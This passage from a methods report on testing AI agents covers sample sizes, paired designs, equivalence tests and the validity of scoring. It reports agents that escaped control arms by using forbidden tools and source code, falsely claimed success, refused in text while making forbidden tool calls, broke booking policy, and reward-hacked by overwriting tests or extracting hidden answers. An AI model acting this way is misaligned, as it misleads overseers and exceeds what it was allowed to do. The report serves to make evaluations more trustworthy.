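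Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent did better. At 70%, a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

### Evidence in favour of teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that teams did better when compute was comparable. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 questions from the same benchmark as the placebo debate. Besides debate, they tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model propose answers, the next layer of copies reads and combines them, and a final copy writes the answer. A single pass scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much compute, the best scores were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for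 debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents.

Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over voting could be due to chance. The differences are more precise than those margins suggest, because all the methods answered the same questions, but the paper gives no margin of error for the differences. The best scores also come from trying many settings on the questions used for scoring, which favours methods with more settings to vary. However, Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns on a second benchmark.

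The advantage may depend on the model, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the 8B model. It may also depend on what the experimenter holds equal between the methods. Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated running time, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched tokens.

Communication can help more when agents hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle that had four possible answers. All five agents saw four clues that favoured a wrong answer, and each also saw two of six further clues that favoured the right one. Debate reached the right answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote among five agents with the clues divided the same way and 1.0% for a vote over 30 answers. This nearly counts as a win for cooperation under the rule on baselines, because the larger vote used only 2.5%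 fewer tokens than the debate.

The win meant little when compared with the results of the other arms. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and a placebo debate with messages about other puzzles was right 24.8% of the time, though its comparison with the real debate is rough because the placebo used more tokens. One agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the real debate's tokens. In the real debate, the agents reinforced one another's wrong answer and rarely shared all their private clues. A stronger model might share its clues better, but a test that divides evidence among a team should still include an arm in which one agent sees all of it, whenever that is possible.

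Teams may also suit work that divides into parallel parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the value of coordination depends on how well it fits the structure of the task, with the largest benefits on tasks that can be broken into parts. If a developer claims that a team finishes sooner, the experiment should measure elapsed time. A faster team may justify its higher cost even if its answers are no better.

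*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models can outperform much larger single models on tasks that need tools, even when the large model has the tools too. This result is useful to a buyer choosing between the two systems. But the systems use different models, so the comparison does not show whether the team would beat one of its own small models working alone with the same budget.

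### A test with simulated customers

Kim and colleagues also found that coordination adds less as the single agent improves. As a practical rule, they suggest that a team helps when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks, and does harm above that level. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in customer service, with a language model playing the customer. The team of agents had one to plan and talk to the customer, one to read and change the database, and one to advise on company policy. They compared it with a single agent using the same model.

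The experiment used about 7,950 simulated conversations, with tasks involving airlines, shops and telephone service. In the main test, the team's members could together write up to four times as much as the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation. The team passed basic checks that it was working in 13 combinations of model and type of service. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other.

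In two of the 12 cases, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would do better, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, the team still lost by 10 points in one of these cases. In the other, it matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens.

Yang and Shi added an arm to find out whether the loss came from dividing the work or from the planning steps that came with the team. In this arm, one agent went through a similar cycle of planning and review, under the team's budget. The table gives success rates for the two combinations in which the rule had predicted a gain:

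| Telephone-service tasks | Ordinary single agent | Single agent with planning and review | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |

Planning and review alone cannot explain the team's results, since one agent doing both beat the team in each case. But the single agent, unlike the team's planner, could also see the descriptions of the database tools while planning. Across the 13 combinations, the team carried out only 25% of the planner's orders for database changes exactly as issued. When Yang and Shi gave the planner the descriptions in a small trial, the share rose to 72%.

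The preregistered plan called for fixing such a fault and rerunning the experiment, but the researchers disclosed that they had not rerun it. The results therefore count against this particular team of agents and do not show how a better-built one would do. When a different model played the simulated customer, the tie became a 10-point win for the team.

### A control arm that recovered the missing tools

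In these comparisons, the experimenters could control what each arm had because the harness determined which tools an agent could call and what it could read. But an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to recover what the experimenter removed. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the agent has to discover. The harness includes tools for checking a theory of the rules against past moves and for planning new moves. To measure what these tools contributed, Wu ran the same model on the same games with only two basic tools, one for looking at the game and one for making moves.

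The harness's other tools were still on the same disk, and all six agents in the control arm found and used them. Three copied the tools into their own folders, and the other three wrote short programs that ran the originals. Each agent used the harness's tools between 92 and 9,148 times. Because both arms had used the harness, Wu withdrew a published claim that its net advantage was "roughly zero". No valid control has been run since, so nobody knows how much the harness adds.

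The same weakness had already inflated a score in the full-harness arm. One agent read all 2,172 lines of a game's source code and scored a perfect 100, but a clean rerun scored 46.91. Wu writes that in both cases only instructions and file placement had separated the agent from the forbidden material.

A control arm therefore needs an enforced barrier, such as a separate machine with no copy of the removed tools, earlier solutions or the game's code. Moving the agent's folder is not enough if the agent can still read the rest of the disk. Before the experiment, the experimenter should try to open the forbidden files from inside the control arm and confirm that every attempt fails. Afterwards, the experimenter should check the control arm's logs to confirm that the agent did not use the removed tools.

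## How many runs a test needs

An experiment with a properly isolated control arm can still mislead if it is too small. On 7 April 2026, a blog about the open-source coding agent gptme announced that a library of more than 130 stored lessons had raised the agent's pass rate by 33 percentage points, from six of nine test scenarios to all nine. A day later, *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (Bob, 2026), on the same blog, reported two repeats of the experiment. The agent passed eight scenarios both with and without the lessons in the first repeat, and seven both with and without them in the second.

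A short calculation would have shown that the original claim had weak support. A paired test counts only the three scenarios whose result changed between arms, not the six that the agent passed in both. If the lessons made no difference, each change was equally likely to go either way, so the chance that all three went the same way was 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the component does nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. Five changes in one direction give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a significant result would have required at least six of the nine scenarios to change.

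There were other warning signs. Bob acknowledged that the same three scenarios had given inconsistent results before, and that a test that morning on eight scenarios had found no difference.

### The size of the effect and the number of runs

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks and a developer claims that a new component raises this to 60%. If all the runs are independent, the number needed in each arm is approximately

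n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the experiment needs about 390 runs in each arm.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,570 runs per arm. The invented hotel experiment, with 100 requests in each arm, had just under an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 17 percentage points.

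### Repeats of the same task

An experimenter with 50 tasks might run each one five times and count 250 runs. But five runs of one task are not independent, because an agent tends to keep passing easy tasks and failing hard ones. The within-task correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if a task always has the same outcome. With a correlation of 0.6, the 250 runs are worth

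250 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 74 independent runs

where 4 is the number of extra runs per task. Ten runs of each task would raise the figure only to 78, and no number of repeats could take it above 83. Doubling the number of tasks to 100, with five runs each, would raise it to 147.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran search agents 64 times on each question in the GAIA benchmark. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. They show that spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate. But their basic formula for the margin of error treats every run as independent. In the example with 50 tasks, it would give a margin of about 6 points around a score of 50%, but the correct margin is about 11 points.

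*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a mistake in its own planning. Its power calculation used pairs of runs as the unit, but the 468 pairs collected per model came from only 36 tasks. The paper's later analysis uses the task as the unit, so the planned power no longer applies. It concludes that "More tasks, not more replicates, would raise" the power. A simple way to analyse repeated runs correctly is to average them into one value per task before the statistical test, as *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) does in its study of two agents.

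Separate tasks can also be related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the score. But in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of 84 game-programming tasks set in 11 shared game worlds, the same kind of correction increased the standard errors by only 6% on average.

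Repeating the same tasks is enough if the claim covers only those tasks. Bob suggested at least ten trials to detect a gain of 10 to 15 points. That is reasonable for the nine scenarios in the test: if six always pass and the other three pass half the time, ten trials per arm can detect a gain of about 12 points. Those trials would not show that the lessons help with other scenarios.

### Running the same tasks in both arms

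Correlation between results on the same task makes repeats less valuable, but it helps when both arms run the same tasks, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The table assumes 80% power and a starting success rate of 50%. The last column also assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the two arms' results on a task.

| True success rate with the component | Different tasks in each arm: runs per arm | Same tasks in both arms: number of tasks, each run once per arm |
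|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,570 | 620 |
| 60% | 390 | 150 |
| 70% | 90 | 40 |

For the rise to 60%, pairing cuts the total from about 780 runs to about 300. The saving shrinks as more tasks end differently in the two arms. A correlation of 0.6 means that about 21% of tasks do, and chance alone can produce nearly that many. When Liu and Han reran the same harness, a median of 13% of outcomes changed. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested a small coding agent, found 19%. If the results in the two arms were unrelated, half the tasks would end differently and pairing would save nothing.

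Repeats are more useful in a paired experiment because pairing cancels out the differences in difficulty between questions. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using ten times as many questions instead would reduce it to 4.2. Repeats can't remove the variation caused by a component helping on some tasks and not on others.

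Variation between independent attempts can limit a test more than measurement noise does. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compared harnesses before and after models revised them, in 27 independent attempts at improvement. The smallest average change the experiment could detect was about 6.4 points. The paper estimates that unlimited repeats of every measurement would lower this only to 5.9, because the attempts themselves differed so much. This estimate rests on an assumed level of measurement noise.

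### Tasks that cannot change the result

A task that the agent solves in both arms, or fails in both, provides no evidence about which arm is better. Such tasks can make up most of an experiment. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, compared two systems in 180 pairs of runs. In 144 pairs, both systems passed or both failed. One system won 21 of the other 36 pairs and lost 15, a split that chance could easily produce.

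If the agent rarely fails without the component, the experiment may have too few failures to show that the component helps. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested methods that check a model's answer and replace it if it looks doubtful. The model got 56 of 60 maths problems right without help, so even a perfect checker could correct only four answers. That would give a p-value of 0.125, and a significant result needed six corrections. Sethi noticed this only after running the experiment, and recommends counting the model's unaided failures before testing a checker.

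A short pilot can identify tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on 16. An experimenter could concentrate on the mixed cases if they chose them before the main experiment, but the result would apply only to tasks of that kind. If results stay the same on half of a customer's tasks, a gain of 20 points on the other half is a gain of 10 points overall. The experimenter also needs tasks that the agent always passes, to check whether the component does any harm.

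Another remedy is partial credit. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 tasks in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a software fault. A change in the agent's actions could alter the score on 73.2% of tasks with pass-or-fail scoring, and on 98.6% when the score was the share of the correct files found. Partial credit helps only if it measures what the claim is about, since a customer may have no use for a repair that is 80% complete.

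### When a test finds no difference

A nonsignificant result does not show that a component has no effect. *One Run Is Not Enough* tested whether a coding agent does better with a reminder of its last finding after older material has dropped out of its context. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it, a difference of 8.3 percentage points (p = 0.22). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −2.1 to +18.3 points, which includes both zero and gains large enough to be useful.

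The researchers then added 50 tasks in a preregistered extension. The combined interval ruled out gains of more than about 6 points and harms of more than about 8. This is more informative than "no significant difference", because a buyer who needs a 10-point gain now knows the reminder is very unlikely to provide it.

An equivalence test formalizes this kind of conclusion. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says that researchers should justify this choice on practical grounds before they see the data. At the usual 5% level, the component passes the standard test if the 90% confidence interval for its effect rules out both a gain and a loss as large as the margin. The reminder would pass with a margin of 10 points but not with one of 5.

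Narrow margins need large experiments. If the true effect is zero, the number of paired tasks needed for 80% power is about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²

where d is the share of tasks that end differently in the two arms and m is the margin. With d = 0.2 and a margin of 5 points, the answer is about 680 tasks. With a margin of 2 points, it is about 4,300. The plan in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) acknowledges the problem. Its experiment is equivalent to 400 to 550 independent pairs and can detect differences of 8 to 10 points, but its 5-point equivalence margins would require about 1,500.

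Developers often claim equivalence without any such test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one made smaller so that it runs more cheaply) performed as well as the original. None had a margin set in advance. The paper's formula for planning a test uses 0.84 where the formula above uses 1.28. Each half of the test then has 80% power, but the chance of passing both is only 60%, so the paper's sample sizes are too small.

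Passing an equivalence test on average scores does not show that two systems behave alike. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions and found that their average scores differed by only 0.58 points. But 9.1% of the questions were answered correctly only by the first version, and 8.5% only by the second.

Clustering can also make an equivalence result look too precise. *Change2Task* (2026) compared agents' results on original programming tasks and on rebuilt versions of them. In 133 of 2,400 matched pairs, the agent succeeded only on the original, and in 135 it succeeded only on the rebuilt version. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates was −1.25 to +1.42 percentage points. That interval was calculated as if all 2,400 pairs were independent, but they came from only 200 tasks, each run three times by each of four agents, so the true uncertainty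 is probably larger.

### Many outcomes and early stopping

Some experiments test many outcomes at once. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared four kinds of memory with no memory, using three models and 19 tasks, a total of 228 comparisons. If memory had no effect, about 11 of them would still be expected to have p-values below 0.05.

The paper uses Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold for each. The smallest must be below 0.05/228, or about 0.0002, the next below 0.05/227, and so on until one fails. But an exact test on five pairs of runs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so no effect could pass under that test, however large. The paper also reports t-tests, which can give smaller p-values but rely on assumptions that five pairs are too few to check. An experimenter who wants to test many outcomes therefore needs more runs for each.

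The correction has to cover every comparison made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to every comparison by default, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Stopping as soon as the result looks good causes a similar problem. Suppose a component does nothing, and an experimenter checks the results at up to five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%, and with ten checks it is about 19%. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by planning the checks and using a stricter threshold. With five checks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall risk at 5%.

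Preregistration also guards against changing the test between attempts. Before the run that showed the gain, Bob had added a ninth scenario and loaded more lessons. To Bob's credit, the blog had also published the null result from that morning.

### Run-to-run noise and server resources

Bjarnason and colleagues recently found that an unchanged agent's score typically has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between complete passes through their 500 programming tasks. With that much variation, each agent needs about nine passes to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 passes, or 18,000 runs, to detect a gain of 1 point.

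The noise differs greatly between benchmarks and models. *AgentSWE* (2026) repeatedly measured the same starting agents on five benchmarks, and the standard deviation ranged from 4.5 to 20.8 points. On the noisiest benchmark, two scores for the same unchanged agent could easily differ by 20 points. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two older Claude models, whose average grades were only 0.001 apart.

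Results are even noisier when a team tests agents on a single task of its own. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that comparing two agents on the same model by their averages over three runs each would put the weaker agent ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. A few runs still helped with the task itself, because the best rule-abiding program from three attempts was reliably better than the program from a single attempt.

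More runs do not help if the two arms run on different computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with resources strictly limited to the benchmark's recommended levels.

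Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that need more memory, such as installing large software packages, and the score rose by almost 4 points. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resources are documented and matched.

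Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, moving an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and a larger per-task budget closed the gap. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

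## Measuring what the agent did, not what it reports

If an experiment scores its runs wrongly, adding runs or using matching computers will not fix it. Experimenters can usually choose between several measures of success, and the safest are those that depend least on what the agent writes about its own work. The table lists five, with the preferred one at the top.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
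|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state, fixed before the run | A program compares the database, files or web page with the required result | Forbidden steps along the way, false statements to the user, damage outside the part checked |
| Record of actions | A program searches the log of commands and tool calls | Whether the actions had the intended effect, and anything the harness did not log |
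| Human reader who does not know the arm | A person reads the run and applies written criteria | Details in long transcripts; reading is also too slow for thousands of runs |
| Model judge | A language model reads the run and gives a verdict | Forbidden actions in a conversation that reads well |
| The agent's own report | The experimenter accepts the agent's closing message | Any failure that the agent overlooked or did not admit |

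Checking the final state first suits claims about whether the agent completed its task. For a claim about conduct, such as that an agent never cancels a booking without permission, the record of actions comes first, because a forbidden step may not show in the final state.

### The agent's own report

An independent developer tested whether agents report their failures by running a browser agent 160 times, with two models, four tasks and 20 runs of each combination. After each run, a program checked the web page against a condition that the developer had set beforehand and never shown to the agent. For the login task, the page had to show a "Logout" link. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent failed but reported success.

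| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching a target number of page elements | 18 | 20 |
| Using controls that change | 20 | 19 |
| Deleting elements until one is left | 12 | 2 |

No agent reported a failure. In 64 of the 160 runs, the agent succeeded and reported success. In 91 it failed but still reported success, and in the other five it reached the step limit without reporting anything. A count based on the closing messages would therefore show 155 successes, of which only 41% were real.

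The developer had earlier run the login task with an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, which falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs. In a typical failure, the agent logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked it. This logged the agent out and brought back the "Login" link, which the agent cited in its closing message as proof that it had logged in.

These figures come from four small tasks and two models that were not among the strongest of 2026, so they are not a general rate of false reports. One person also wrote the harness, ran the tests and checked the results. Agents can be candid. When the developer ended the login session halfway through the task, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs, perhaps because a returning login page is hard to overlook. More capable models are not necessarily more candid. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6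 Sol and noted its tendency to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour.

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is also a kind of self-report, because the agent is describing its own conduct. GAP, a benchmark by Cartagena and Teixeira, gives agents harmful requests and records both their written answers and their tool calls. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), which proposes a format for publishing records of runs, reanalysed the GAP data. Of the 4,855 responses that GAP had labelled safe based on their text, 1,002 (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls. In 997 of those, the agent refused the request in writing while carrying out a forbidden action. The requests were harmful by design, so the rate would not apply to ordinary work, but it shows how much a safety test can miss if it checks only the text.

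### Final states and records of actions

Checking the final state avoids this problem but shows little about how the agent got there. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Depending on the model and the type of service, the agent committed a violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that passed, such as telling the customer about a nonexistent rule or claiming to have done something it had not. A model judge, GPT-5, identified the violations and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases by hand and confirmed that the problem was real.

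Checks of actions have the opposite weakness if they require one particular sequence of steps, because an agent may find another valid route. Masters and colleagues rescored the same τ-bench runs by the final database and by the list of tool calls. Switching between the two methods changed scores by 16.9 percentage points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is usually safer to judge success by the final state and to search the record of actions for specific steps that the agent had to take or avoid.

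The record of the agent's actions also has to be accurate. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) cites a public report on an archive of τ-bench airline runs. In 1,523 of 2,334 records, the scoring software had added steps from the benchmark's reference answer to the end of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the full correct sequence appeared even though the agent had called no tools.

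### Model judges and human readers

Companies that deploy agents rarely have an answer key for each customer's request, so many have a model read and judge the conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge with other measures on 2,160 runs of a later version of τ-bench. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice, but it agreed with the check of the final state on only 56.2% of runs, so a judge's consistency is poor evidence of its accuracy.

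Two people independently labelled 120 of the runs, and in 11 of them the agent had made a change to the database that company policy forbade. In one, an airline customer asked to cancel a booking that policy did not allow to be cancelled, and the agent cancelled it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11 forbidden changes, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

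A simple program that used no model caught all 11 by checking whether the task required a change and whether the agent had made one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the program used the answer key to determine whether a change was required. The program would also pass an agent that changed the wrong booking when the task required a change.

Model judges do better when the transcript contains everything they need. Chen gave a judge 106 runs that a mechanical rule had classed as stuck and 106 that it had not, and asked whether the agent in each run had stopped making progress. The judge came from a different model family and could not see which group a run belonged to. It agreed with the rule on 98.1% of the runs for which it gave a usable verdict.

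Small choices in how a judge is set up can change the result considerably. By varying the setup, Gupta and colleagues got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for identical answers. They also point out that some judges' instructions contain leading phrases, such as "I am worried it might be harmful", which may bias the verdict.

Human readers are the usual standard for testing a judge, but high agreement with them can mislead. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, a set of tests for deception whose developers reported 97.1% agreement with people, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. People and a model can agree on such cases without either being right. Readers should also not know which arm of the experiment a run came from, since someone who expects a component to help may give the runs that include it the benefit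 of the doubt.

### Scores that agents obtain by cheating

An automatic check that looks sound can still fail if the agent finds a way around it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs. It could do this by overwriting the tests with one that always passes.

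Reward hacking has also changed prominent estimates of what agents can do. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

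*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR looks for such cases. METR runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores.

Estimates for the later GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on how METR treated cheating that METR did not consider any of them robust. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

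| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring runs in which the agent cheated can distort the result. Counting them all as failures can understate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it did not do, and leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. For a claim that an agent completes work, the standard method of counting them as failures is sensible, because a customer who receives a faked result has not received the work. The experimenter should choose the scoring method before seeing the scores.

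### Broken tasks and faulty checks

Agents can also get undeserved credit without trying to cheat. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers two kinds of validity. A task is valid if only an agent with the ability being tested can complete it, and an outcome measure is valid if it passes only agents that have completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity.

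Their best-known example is an agent that does nothing and passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In those tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply does that too. It outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

Later versions have repaired many of the benchmark's tasks, but it is unclear whether they have fixed this flaw. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, announced a newer version in *𝜏³-Bench*. The announcement describes corrected answers, clearer tasks and stricter criteria, but gives no score for a do-nothing agent. Princeton's leaderboard for agents offers a reduced set of 26 airline tasks. According to its description, the 24 excluded tasks had problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictions of company policy and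 dates in the past. Those faults are different from letting an agent pass by doing nothing.

Broken tasks can lower scores as well as raise them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) studied 13 models on the airline tasks. On average, the models passed 20.8% of the original tasks on all five attempts, and 40.0% once the faulty tasks were removed. We would expect this rise if the corrected set is the same 26 tasks and no agent passed a faulty task on all five attempts.

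Scoring software can be wrong even when the tasks are sound. Chen found such an error in his own harness after 4,320 runs on τ-bench's shop tasks. To work out the correct final state, the benchmark's scoring function resets the database and carries out the reference answer, but it does not restore the agent's version. This does not affect the benchmark's own scoring, which records the agent's result before the reset. Chen's harness scored each run again after the session ended, so it compared the reference answer with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

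Chen had kept every tool call, so he could replay them on a clean database and correct the scores. The correction lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

An experimenter might hope that such errors affect both arms equally and cancel out. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates in the two arms, s the share of real successes that the measure passes, and f the share of real failures that it passes. If s and f are the same in both arms, then

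measured difference = (s − f) × (p₂ − p₁)

A judge that passes 95% of successes and 45% of failures would halve the apparent effect, so the experiment would need about four times as many runs to detect it.

Errors that differ between arms are worse because they can show an effect where none exists. Suppose the component under test only makes the agent's closing messages more polished, and the judge passes 55% of failures in that arm instead of 45%. If the true success rate is 50% in both arms and the judge passes 95% of successes in each, the measured success rate will be 75% with the component and 70% without it. More runs would make this false gain look more certain.

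Chen's data show that unequal errors occur in practice. The correction lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 33.6 points but Qwen3.8-Max's by only 24.0. Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score, though by a margin too small to mean much. Afterwards, it was clearly behind both Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max.

### Validating the measure before the experiment

A few runs with known answers would have exposed most of these faults. Chen tested a set of eight checks by planting defects in scoring software. The checks caught 54 of the 57 defects that could be told apart from the working version. The most useful check was a pair of fake runs that should fail, one in which the agent does nothing and one in which it says the right things without doing them. It caught 15 defects that the other seven checks missed.

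All the test runs should go through the same scoring software as the experiment's runs, at the same point in the process.

1. **Known successes.** Score a correct solution to every task. Where a task has more than one valid solution, or more than one acceptable way to write the answer, score those too. All of them should pass.
2. **Known failures.** Score a run that claims success without doing the work, one that does the work but also takes a forbidden step, and one with a nearly correct answer. Chen's checks missed a scoring rule that accepted a required number when it appeared inside a longer one, which a near miss of this kind would catch.
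3. **An agent that does nothing.** Run it on every task. If it passes a task where the right response is to refuse, add a requirement, such as that the agent must look up the booking and explain the refusal to the customer.
4. **Repeated scoring.** Score the same saved runs twice and in a different order. Neither the verdicts nor the saved data should change.
5. **A labelled sample for any model judge.** Fix the judge's model version, instructions and cut-off. Then have people who do not know the arm label runs from both arms, and report separately how many real failures the judge passes and how many real successes it rejects in each arm.

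## Tests of instruction files and memory for coding agents

The companies that make coding agents recommend that every software project include a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A typical file describes how the code is organised, which commands build and test it, and what conventions to follow. Several agents can generate the file with a single command, and more than 60,000 open-source projects have one. The recommendation is based on the claim that agents solve more tasks when they have such a file. Until 2026, the evidence for this claim was mostly developers' anecdotes.

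### The main test

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the claim with four pairings of model and harness: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open Qwen model. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. None of the projects in SWE-bench Lite has a context file written by its developers, so the researchers also built a new benchmark. They searched GitHub for Python projects with a context file, a set of tests and at least 400 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and turned 138 past changes from 12 projects into tasks. An agent running GPT-5.2 wrote the task descriptions and new tests. The researchers inspected them all and loosened the tests for 25 tasks.

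Each of the four agents attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file generated by the command recommended for that agent. On the new tasks, each agent also attempted each one once with the file that the project's developers had written. The table gives the average success rate of the four agents.

| Tasks | No file | Generated file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
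| SWE-bench Lite (300) | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| New benchmark (138) | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The generated files lowered success by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by about 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). Chance could easily produce either difference. The files also raised the average cost of a task by 20% and 23%, respectively, which chance could not plausibly explain. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 points compared with no file (p = 0.21) and raised cost by 19%.

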